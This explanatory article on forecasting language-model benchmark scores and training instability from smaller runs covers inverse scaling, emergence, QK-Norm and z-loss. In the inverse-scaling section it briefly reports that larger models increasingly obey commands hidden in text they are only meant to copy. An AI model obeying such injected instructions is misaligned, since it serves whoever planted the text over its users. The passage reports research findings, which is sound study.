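Meta called the forecast quite accurate and said it only slightly underestimated the final score. The evidence covers one benchmark and, as with OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4, is a plot without a stated error.

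ARC Challenge scores may also have been easy to predict. On school science, a model this strong is probably near the top of the curve, where errors in loss have little effect on the score. In the invented example, a model with a loss of 0.55 scores 94%, and a 3% error in loss changes that by about one point.

The Llama 2 models were trained on different data and used a different tokenizer. Using them assumes that two models with the same loss on the correct answers have about the same accuracy, however they were trained. That seems to have worked here, but I wouldn't rely on it in general. In Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models, newer models scored higher than older ones with the same loss, although that loss was measured on ordinary text and code rather than on the correct answers.

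### The OLMo 2 ladder

A test on OLMo 2, a family of open language models, is more informative because it covers eight benchmarks and includes an error for each. Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on four amounts of data, from 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla amount. They used these models to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

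The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the two targets used about 80 and 200 times as much. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. All the models shared the same basic design and data mixture. For the second step, the team used about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of the ladder models saved during training. It also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to set the top of the curve when the small models are too weak to show it.

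The forecasts for both models were within two points of the actual scores on four of the benchmarks. The average error on the other four was 6.9 points. The table breaks the errors down by step. They are percentages of the actual value, so a 10% error on a score of 60% is six points. The second error column shows the S-curve's error when the team gave it the 7B model's true loss.

| Benchmark | Loss, 7B | Accuracy from true loss, 7B | Both steps, 7B | Both steps, 13B |
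|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Some of the good results were partly luck. On Social IQa, each step was off by more than 4%, but the errors partly cancelled and the final forecast was off by 2%. On ARC-Challenge, the errors added up. The ladder's predicted loss was too high, and its predicted score was too low. Meta's forecast for the same benchmark was also too low, but by much less.

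CommonsenseQA shows the opposite of the steep-slope problem, because the loss forecast for the 13B model was 18.5% too low but the accuracy forecast was off by only 4.7%. An accurate score forecast therefore doesn't prove that the loss forecast it was based on was accurate.

The choice of loss also affects prediction error. When the team replaced the loss on correct answers with ordinary loss on C4, a collection of web text, the error for the 7B model fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Predictions based on a third measure, which also takes the wrong answers into account, were off by 18% and 20% for the two models' MMLU scores. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the loss on correct answers as a general rule, and suggest testing the choice of loss on benchmarks with many questions. OpenBookQA has only 500, so ten changed answers move its score by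 two points.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that any average loss discards useful information and that no simple family of curves fits every benchmark. It proposes a neural network that predicts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign of prediction error that a developer could check before the large run. They measured how much each benchmark's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had dropped from the main test as too noisy, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, one of the dropped benchmarks, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33. Checking for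 noise is still sensible, but so few benchmarks give only weak evidence that it predicts the size of the error.

The format of the questions limits these results too. The team scored each answer option separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the other common format, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. Models below several billion parameters can't do this reliably, so the ladder can forecast only scores in the first format.

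### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For MMLU, the first step predicts the log-probabilities of the answer choices. For HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model must write a program or a solution, the first step predicts a loss in bits per byte.

The largest run in Delphi's fit used 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below the point where accuracy rises clearly above chance, so Marin couldn't use the small runs to find where the S-curve climbs. It instead fitted the curve to models from outside the Delphi family. Its evaluation compares Delphi with Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and an earlier Marin model. If some of the outside models are stronger than the 25-billion-parameter target, the second step needs no extrapolation, but Marin still has to assume, like Meta, that the same curve holds for models trained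 on different data.

Marin's *About Delphi*, the model card for the largest run, gives the 0.2% error in loss but no predicted or measured benchmark scores. The loss result can't substitute for them because it covers general text rather than answers to test questions and doesn't test the second step.

### Apple's direct law

Researchers at Apple left out the intermediate loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), they fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

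−log Q = A / C^α

Apple's formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's HumanEval forecast, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms over problems and Apple took the logarithm of the average. Apple's version is less sensitive to a few very hard problems. It also produces an S-shaped curve by itself, since Q is near zero when C is small and approaches one as C grows.

A multiple-choice score never starts at zero, so the team first rescaled it:

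Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a four-choice test, an accuracy of 25%, the score expected from guessing, becomes 0, and 62.5% becomes 0.5. The researchers estimated the chance level from ten tiny models instead of assuming it.

The study covered 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The main test fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out those that scored within five points of chance, and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

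An error of two points is a real success, but it is still large relative to the improvement expected over such a short extrapolation. Suppose random guessing scores zero on a benchmark, the largest fitted run scores 70%, and α is 0.2. The formula then predicts 78% at 6.7 times the compute. Assuming no improvement would miss by eight points, so an error of two points is a quarter of the improvement.

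Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on the same runs. The direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method averaged 4.4 and 4.7 points. A more flexible direct formula, which allows a bend in the curve, fitted the small runs better than the simple law but predicted the large ones slightly worse, with an average error of 2.0 points.

They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second step amplifying mistakes from the first. This is a reasonable explanation, and ARC-Challenge in the OLMo 2 test is an example. But errors can also cancel, and removing a step does not guarantee a better forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, their average error was more than 30 points. The choice of formula probably matters more than the number of steps.

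The two teams also disagree about how much the choice of intermediate loss matters. Krajewski and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters, because every candidate they tried tracked accuracy closely across their runs. In the OLMo 2 test, changing the measure raised the error on MMLU from about 1% to about 20%. The OLMo 2 result is more relevant to forecasting because it comes from predictions of larger models rather than from the quality of a fit.

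Apple's basic law applies at a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The team extended it with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on a held-out set of the largest runs and the most over-trained ones (160 tokens per parameter). Both versions, like OpenAI's HumanEval formula, imply perfect accuracy with unlimited compute, but the paper also gives a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with faulty questions.

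Each fitted curve is also specific to one data mixture. When the team trained on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed smooth curves, but scores on code and math stayed at chance. The team also found that, even with suitable data, extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that differed between benchmarks.

### Forecasts from other people's models

A developer who can't afford to train a series of small models can use models that others have trained. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) pooled 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

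Pooling by compute is a problem because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this by describing each of 77 models, from 21 families, with three numbers, each a weighted combination of the model's scores on standard benchmarks. Together, the three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

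Their method links compute to a new benchmark through this short list of abilities, S:

S = θ·log C + ν

Error = h·σ(β·S + α)

The coefficients θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently a developer turns compute into ability. The second line is the same for every family, where σ is an S-shaped function and h, β and α are constants fitted for each benchmark.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested it on the 30 that had used more. In May 2024 they also registered their fitted formulas and committed to checking them on future models four months later. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. They reported that the registered predictions held up well on tasks such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and multiplying two-digit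 numbers. Predictions from compute alone were much worse.

This is a good result, but it is easier to get than a forecast from small runs. The formula predicts how well Llama 3.1 405B multiplies from that model's scores on other benchmarks, which don't exist until the model has been trained. The registered test therefore shows that some scores predict others, including for models well outside the original sample. Predicting an untrained model's scores would also require extending the line that relates compute to ability in its family, and many families have only three to five models to fit that line to.

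Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models work as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. On each of two agent benchmarks, they held out the top tenth of models and predicted their scores from those of weaker models. The forecasts were accurate, but they covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

### What the accurate forecasts have in common

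The distances in the table are measured from the largest run in each fit. For Llama 3 and Delphi, they apply only to the first step, because both used outside or older models for the second step.

| Forecast | Distance | Benchmarks | Average error | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's direct law | up to 6.7× | 12 | 2.0 points | Held-out test |
| OLMo 2, 7B | about 80× | 8 | 3.8 points | Held-out test |
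| OLMo 2, 13B | about 200× | 8 | 4.2 points | Held-out test |
| Delphi, 25B | 275× | 3 | Not given in the model card | Method described, no scores |
| Llama 3 405B | 3,800× | 1 | Small on a plot | Published with the result |

Apple's test has the lowest average error in the table, but it covers less than a tenfold increase in compute. Predicting over such a short range is much easier, as Winogrande shows. Bhagia and colleagues left that benchmark out of their main test because they considered it too noisy, while Apple's law predicted its score to within 1.2 points. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute, and no test with a published error for each benchmark covers a range close to that.

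In both the OLMo 2 and Apple tests, the small and large models shared a data mixture and basic design, and the developers measured their benchmark scores straight after pretraining. Later stages such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can change those scores greatly. Krajewski and colleagues say forecasts covering those stages may need different formulas.

Large benchmarks with steady scores were also easier to predict. MMLU and HellaSwag have at least five times as many questions as the others in the OLMo 2 test, and the predictions for both were among its successes. Averaging over benchmarks has a similar effect. In their study of over-trained models, Gadre and colleagues predicted only the average error over 17 tasks.

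Bhagia and colleagues later used the same 16 small models to predict the benchmark scores of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which took about 590 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The errors were larger than for the 7B and 13B models, though the steadier benchmarks were again easier to predict.

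## Why do benchmark forecasts fail?

Benchmark forecasts fail when scores do not rise with scale along the curve estimated from small models. On some tasks, scores stay at chance and then jump. On others, scores fall as models grow, and sometimes rise again at larger scales. Even on ordinary multiple-choice tests, accuracy tracks compute much less closely than loss does.

### Scores that jump after a flat stretch

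*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of its examples is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model, which took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, did far better. A forecast fitted only to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters would have predicted a score near zero for the 13-billion-parameter model, which used only about twice as much compute as the largest of them. GPT-3's threshold would not have helped much in forecasting other model families either, since Google's LaMDA models improved only at about 10^23 FLOP.

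GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested training a different kind of network. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, later beat chance without that change. The diagnosis was therefore wrong, and extrapolating from the flat scores would have given a wrong forecast too.

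A forecast that flat performance will stay flat is sometimes right, at least for the models available. In 2022, neither GPT-3 nor PaLM beat chance at any size on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. Compute alone doesn't determine when models start to beat chance. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained with slightly more compute, did not. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody has tested each difference between the two models separately.

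### Scores that fall as models grow

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organizers tested the tasks on models from several developers, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models that contestants couldn't use to design their tasks. They also hired people to answer a sample of each task's questions, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Without that check, a contestant could have produced inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong.

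In Memo Trap, one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model has to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder". In NeQA, the model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models perform at about chance, while larger ones choose "dog" because they use the fact that a beagle is a dog but fail to account for the "not".

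McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A larger model may stick more to text it has memorized, or imitate human errors in its training data more closely. It may do an easier task that resembles the one in the prompt, as in NeQA, or follow an accidental pattern in the prompt's examples, as in Hindsight Neglect.

On NeQA, many model families stayed near chance up to about 10^22 FLOP and then dropped below it. A forecaster extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted chance accuracy, and one who expected a sudden improvement would have got the direction wrong. Prompt Injection, another Inverse Scaling Prize winner, tests whether a model obeys a command hidden in text it should only copy. The models' loss on the correct response improved until about 10^21 FLOP, as they learned to copy, and then worsened as they began to follow the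 hidden command. A curve fitted to the models below 10^21 FLOP would have given a confident forecast of further improvement.

The contest rewarded people for finding such tasks, so it can't show how common they are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 problems (about 8%) from five standard datasets. That may be an overestimate, because picking out individual problems after seeing the scores will turn up some reversals by chance. Reversals that recur across developers are less likely to be due to chance. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks with inverse scaling in at least three of four families of models that handle both images and text.

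### Falls that reverse

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models on the 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one.

The published scores of the PaLM models allow a simple forecasting test. The forecasts in the table come from fitting a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute for the three smaller models and extending it to the largest, which used 8.7 times as much compute as the second largest.

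| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | Forecast for 540B | Actual, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the Unknown (choose the more informative fact) | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 44.1% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 59.9% |
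| Repetitive Algebra (solve a simple equation) | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 52.5% | 90.6% |

The same method forecast the score on Into the Unknown almost exactly but missed by 34 points on Sig Figs, and nothing in the smaller models' scores distinguished the two tasks. The forecast for Repetitive Algebra was even further off, although scores on that task improved at every model size.

Ten of the 11 tasks use accuracy, and the straight-line forecasts for those ten miss by 25 points on average. Assuming that the largest model would score the same as the 62-billion-parameter one gives an average miss of 18 points. Scores on three of the ten had already turned upward by 62 billion parameters, so a straight line was a poor choice for them. Without those three, both methods miss by about 16 points, which means that extending the trend was about as accurate as reusing the latest score.

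Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped tasks, where scores fall and then rise as models grow, contain a distractor, an easier task that competes with the real one. Small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. If they are right, falling scores could mean that a model is partway to solving the task, but they would not show how much more compute it needs.

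McKenzie and colleagues accept that many trends reversed but point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones. GPT-4, released later, did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

The trends also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the trends for all four tasks on which performance had kept getting worse became U-shaped or flat. The largest model's accuracy on Redefine rose from 44.1% to 69.1%. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model.

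### How often do scores follow a simple curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to measure how common irregular scaling is. They took the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models for the study of over-training, and plotted each task's score against loss on held-out text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to

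score = a·e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants. This becomes a straight line if one plots the score against e^(cL). Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met the standard. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks with falling scores, scores that change direction, a lot of noise, no visible trend, or a sudden breakthrough.

The 39% figure depends on a loose criterion, since the paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit and another researcher could sort borderline tasks differently. Scores in the breakthrough group follow an S-shaped curve, which is what the second step of a two-step forecast uses. Counting these tasks as irregular makes sense for extending a straight line, but it understates how many tasks follow some known curve. Noise and missing trends may also come from short tests or weak models rather than from the task itself.

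Lourie and colleagues may also have undercounted failures. They checked whether a curve describes all the models, including the largest. Predicting the largest from the others is harder, so some of the 18 tasks that passed their check might still have produced bad forecasts.

Their comparison of experimental settings doesn't depend on the cutoff they chose. Gadre's team and Magnusson's team both trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the Gadre team's data but followed a clean curve in the Magnusson team's. On BoolQ, the Gadre team's scores showed a trend but the Magnusson team's didn't, apparently because the Magnusson team's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

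Some of the differences between the teams mattered more than they appear to. The first team's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing. The software for another benchmark, Social IQa, had wrong answers marked as correct, so Lourie and colleagues left it out of their analysis. A forecast can't be expected to hold with an error like that, but a forecaster who uses published scores might not know about it.

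The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large text collection, follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4. When it is measured on computer code, the C4 models seem much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same switch reverses which training text looks better. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes one conversion from general loss to score will hold for models trained on other data.

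### How accuracy loses its link to compute

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the way researchers calculate multiple-choice accuracy. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and then takes three steps:

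- Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability. At this point, the correct answer is competing with everything else the model could write.
- Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share among them.
- Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

The probabilities of the wrong options matter at the second step. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. The model is right if the other 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong options, at 20% each, but wrong if it all falls on one of them.

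The next table shows the probabilities for one invented question across three models of increasing size. They are small because most of the probability goes to text that isn't among the options.

| Model | Correct option | Three wrong options | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.6% | 33% | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 6%, 1%, 1% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 16% | 12%, 2%, 2% | 50% | Right |

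The probability of the correct answer quadruples with each increase in model size, so its loss falls by the same 1.39 nats each time. The chosen answer still goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model gets it wrong because it has learned what kind of answer fits the question, which also raises the probability of one of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks by calculating how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That proportion fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options, and the correlations were weaker still with accuracy. Converting log-probability to probability did not affect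 rank correlations, because it never changes which of two models scores higher. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

They argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because a shift between two wrong options changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. This seems too strong as a general rule. Unrelated shifts on thousands of questions should partly cancel, which may be why the OLMo 2 forecasts did well on large benchmarks such as MMLU. But shifts in the same direction will not cancel, as in NeQA, where a model's growing knowledge makes the wrong option more attractive on many questions.

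A forecaster could try to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be possible, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. However, for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Including the wrong options in an average does not solve the problem, as the OLMo 2 forecasts for MMLU showed.

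### Does the choice of metric create emergence?

In 2023 Schaeffer and two co-authors claimed that sudden jumps in measured capability, known as emergence, come from the researcher's choice of metric rather than from a sudden change in the model, according to the summary in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). A metric that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look like a jump.

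Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gives a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token the score is still only 3%, but at 90% it is 35% and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement in accuracy per token would therefore produce almost no change in the score at first and then a steep climb.

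*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already found some support for this view. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers was improving even among small models that scored near chance. But jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there is no partial credit. The improving loss also didn't show at what scale the scores would jump.

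Snell and colleagues object that they still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise when they scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the correct answer, a smooth measure. They also point out that in many practical settings, the quantity people care about is discontinuous. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a company deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know how often its programs work, not how probable each token was.

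The metric explanation is therefore partly right. A smooth measure can show progress before the benchmark score moves, but to predict the score, forecasters still have to convert that measure into it.

### Finding the threshold early

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in task performance using only models that still performed at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, so the jump appears in weaker models, and with more examples it appears in even weaker ones.

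They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss L as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss falls to the threshold E, and then rises along a line with slope A. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

Some researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit a curve with constants k, α and C, and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The extended curve predicts the loss at which a model should beat chance without fine-tuning.

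The team fitted this formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks. They also left out more and more of the 3-billion model's later checkpoints to measure how early a prediction could succeed. For MMLU, predictions still worked when the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model in the fit. The limit was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgment), and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

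A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide for such short extrapolations. On the earlier example curve, lowering the loss by that much at 10^22 FLOP takes about three times as much compute. A forecast could therefore misplace the threshold by almost the full distance it extrapolated and still count as a success, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

For a harder case, the team used Meta's Llama 2 models, which solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve on APPS at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this with Llama 2, because its largest model has 70 billion parameters. Llama 3 405B falls within the predicted range, but Meta trained it on different data, so it isn't a fair test.

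To use fine-tuning, a forecaster must also know which ability to look for and have examples of it. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Learning the curve from other runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts benchmark scores with a neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a chosen formula. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. To forecast a new run, it takes the model's benchmark scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the later scores with a range of uncertainty.

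NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though the curves were given the model's true future loss. NeuNeu was also more accurate on 13 tasks left out of its training than S-shaped curves fitted directly to those tasks. About 78% of the actual scores fell inside its predicted ranges, which should have contained 80%.

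NeuNeu predicts the rest of a training run from its first 20%, so it extrapolates by at most a factor of five in compute. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but it can't forecast the performance of a large model that nobody has begun to train.

The NeuNeu network worked on larger models than those it was trained on, including a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different design and Pythia 12B, which has 12 times as many parameters as the largest training model. The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on these unfamiliar models as on new runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu would also require the developer to complete a fifth of the 12-billion-parameter model's training first.

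Most of the improvement seems to come from those early scores. A version of the network given only past scores, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The S-shaped curves did not use the new run's scores, so the comparison partly measures the value of having those scores rather than a better scaling law.

Some of the 66 tasks were also easy to forecast because small models barely improve on them. On MMLU, for example, always predicting the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. On BoolQ, NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points, slightly worse than that of a formula that allows one bend in the curve. All 66 were classification tasks, so the test did not cover writing programs or working through math problems, where a single mistake can ruin the answer.

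## Why do large runs become unstable when small ones were not?

A loss forecast assumes that the large run will train as smoothly as the small ones did, but in some large runs the loss jumps, or rises and never recovers, with settings that caused no trouble at smaller sizes. This usually happens because some quantity inside the network grows with model size or training length until it passes a limit that the small runs never reached.

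### Spikes and divergences

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. *Every FLOP Counts*, a 2025 report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random. In a divergence, the loss keeps rising or stays high until the developer steps in.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models with up to 375 billion parameters, has examples of both kinds of spike. In one, the largest model's loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. In the other, its loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The loss still hadn't fully recovered when that stretch of training ended, more than 400 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

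To count spikes consistently, the team used a score from its earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025):

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the current loss, m is the median over a recent window, and MAD is the median distance of recent losses from that median. A spike begins when z passes 5.

A scaling law predicts the loss a large model will reach if training works, but not how likely training is to become unstable. Its inputs are usually parameters, tokens and compute, with no term for learning rate, number format or network depth, and researchers normally fit it to runs that trained well.

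### Attention logits that grow too large

A Transformer's attention layers control how much each token draws on the others. For tokens i and j, a layer computes a score called an attention logit:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The query q_i and key k_j are vectors of length d that the layer calculates from the two tokens. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to one.

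The logit is a product of queries and keys, so it grows ninefold if both triple in size. If a token can attend to two others, with logits of 1 and 2, the weights are 27% and 73%. At logits of 9 and 18, they are 0.01% and 99.99%, so almost all the attention goes to one token. Training then has trouble correcting this, because a small change in the logits barely changes the weights.

Google researchers met this problem while building a vision transformer, a Transformer that processes images, with 22 billion parameters. The largest earlier dense model of this type had about 4 billion. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps, with attention weights close to all-or-nothing. They fixed it by normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them:

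softmax[ LN(XW_Q) · LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d ]

X holds the layer's inputs, W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys, and LN rescales each vector to a standard size, so larger values in W_Q and W_K no longer produce larger logits. This remedy, often called QK-Norm, stopped the divergence in an 8-billion-parameter test model, and the team used it in the full model.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a different method for its language model Kimi K2, adding a step called QK-Clip to Muon, its optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters). As *Motif 3* (2026) describes the rule, if a head's largest logit S exceeds a threshold τ after an update, the optimizer shrinks that head's query and key weights to bring the logit back toward τ. Splitting the reduction equally between the two multiplies each set of weights by √(τ/S). Kimi K2's threshold was 100, so with an equal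 split, a head whose largest logit reached 400 would have both sets of weights halved.

QK-Clip changes only heads whose attention logits exceed a threshold, but it can still cause problems when several heads share the same keys. In early tests for *Motif 3*, it shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, and they fell toward zero.

Large logits can also be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model. Further training changed that maximum by no more than 1%. Continued logit growth is therefore probably a better warning sign than a high value.

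### Output logits that drift

The last layer of a language model produces one logit y_i for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(y_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to keep the logits near zero.

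Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* why logits drift and why the drift matters. The gradients for the output layer (the directions in which to change its parameters) add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent would not move the average logit. Adam, the standard optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so the updates no longer add up to zero and the average logit can drift.

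The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But developers often train in bfloat16, which stores numbers just above 1 in steps of less than 0.01 and numbers between 128 and 256 in steps of 1. Logits of 200.0 and 200.4 would both round to 200, which erases a difference that should make the second token about 1.5 times as likely as the first.

Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million parameters, trained at a high learning rate for about 28 times the Chinchilla amount of data. The run with the lowest precision in its output layer diverged first, and a mixed-precision run diverged later. A run with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable, although its logits grew too. Two 404-million-parameter models had nearly identical loss curves for most of training, until the model with the higher learning rate began to get worse and never recovered.

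They call these late failures time-bomb spikes. Short runs can miss them, because a small model trained on the Chinchilla amount of data could look stable under a recipe that fails at ten times that amount. However, the learning rates in these experiments were deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how soon an ordinary run would fail.

The standard remedy is z-loss, a small penalty that PaLM's developers introduced:

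total loss = ordinary loss + 10^(−4) × (log Z)²

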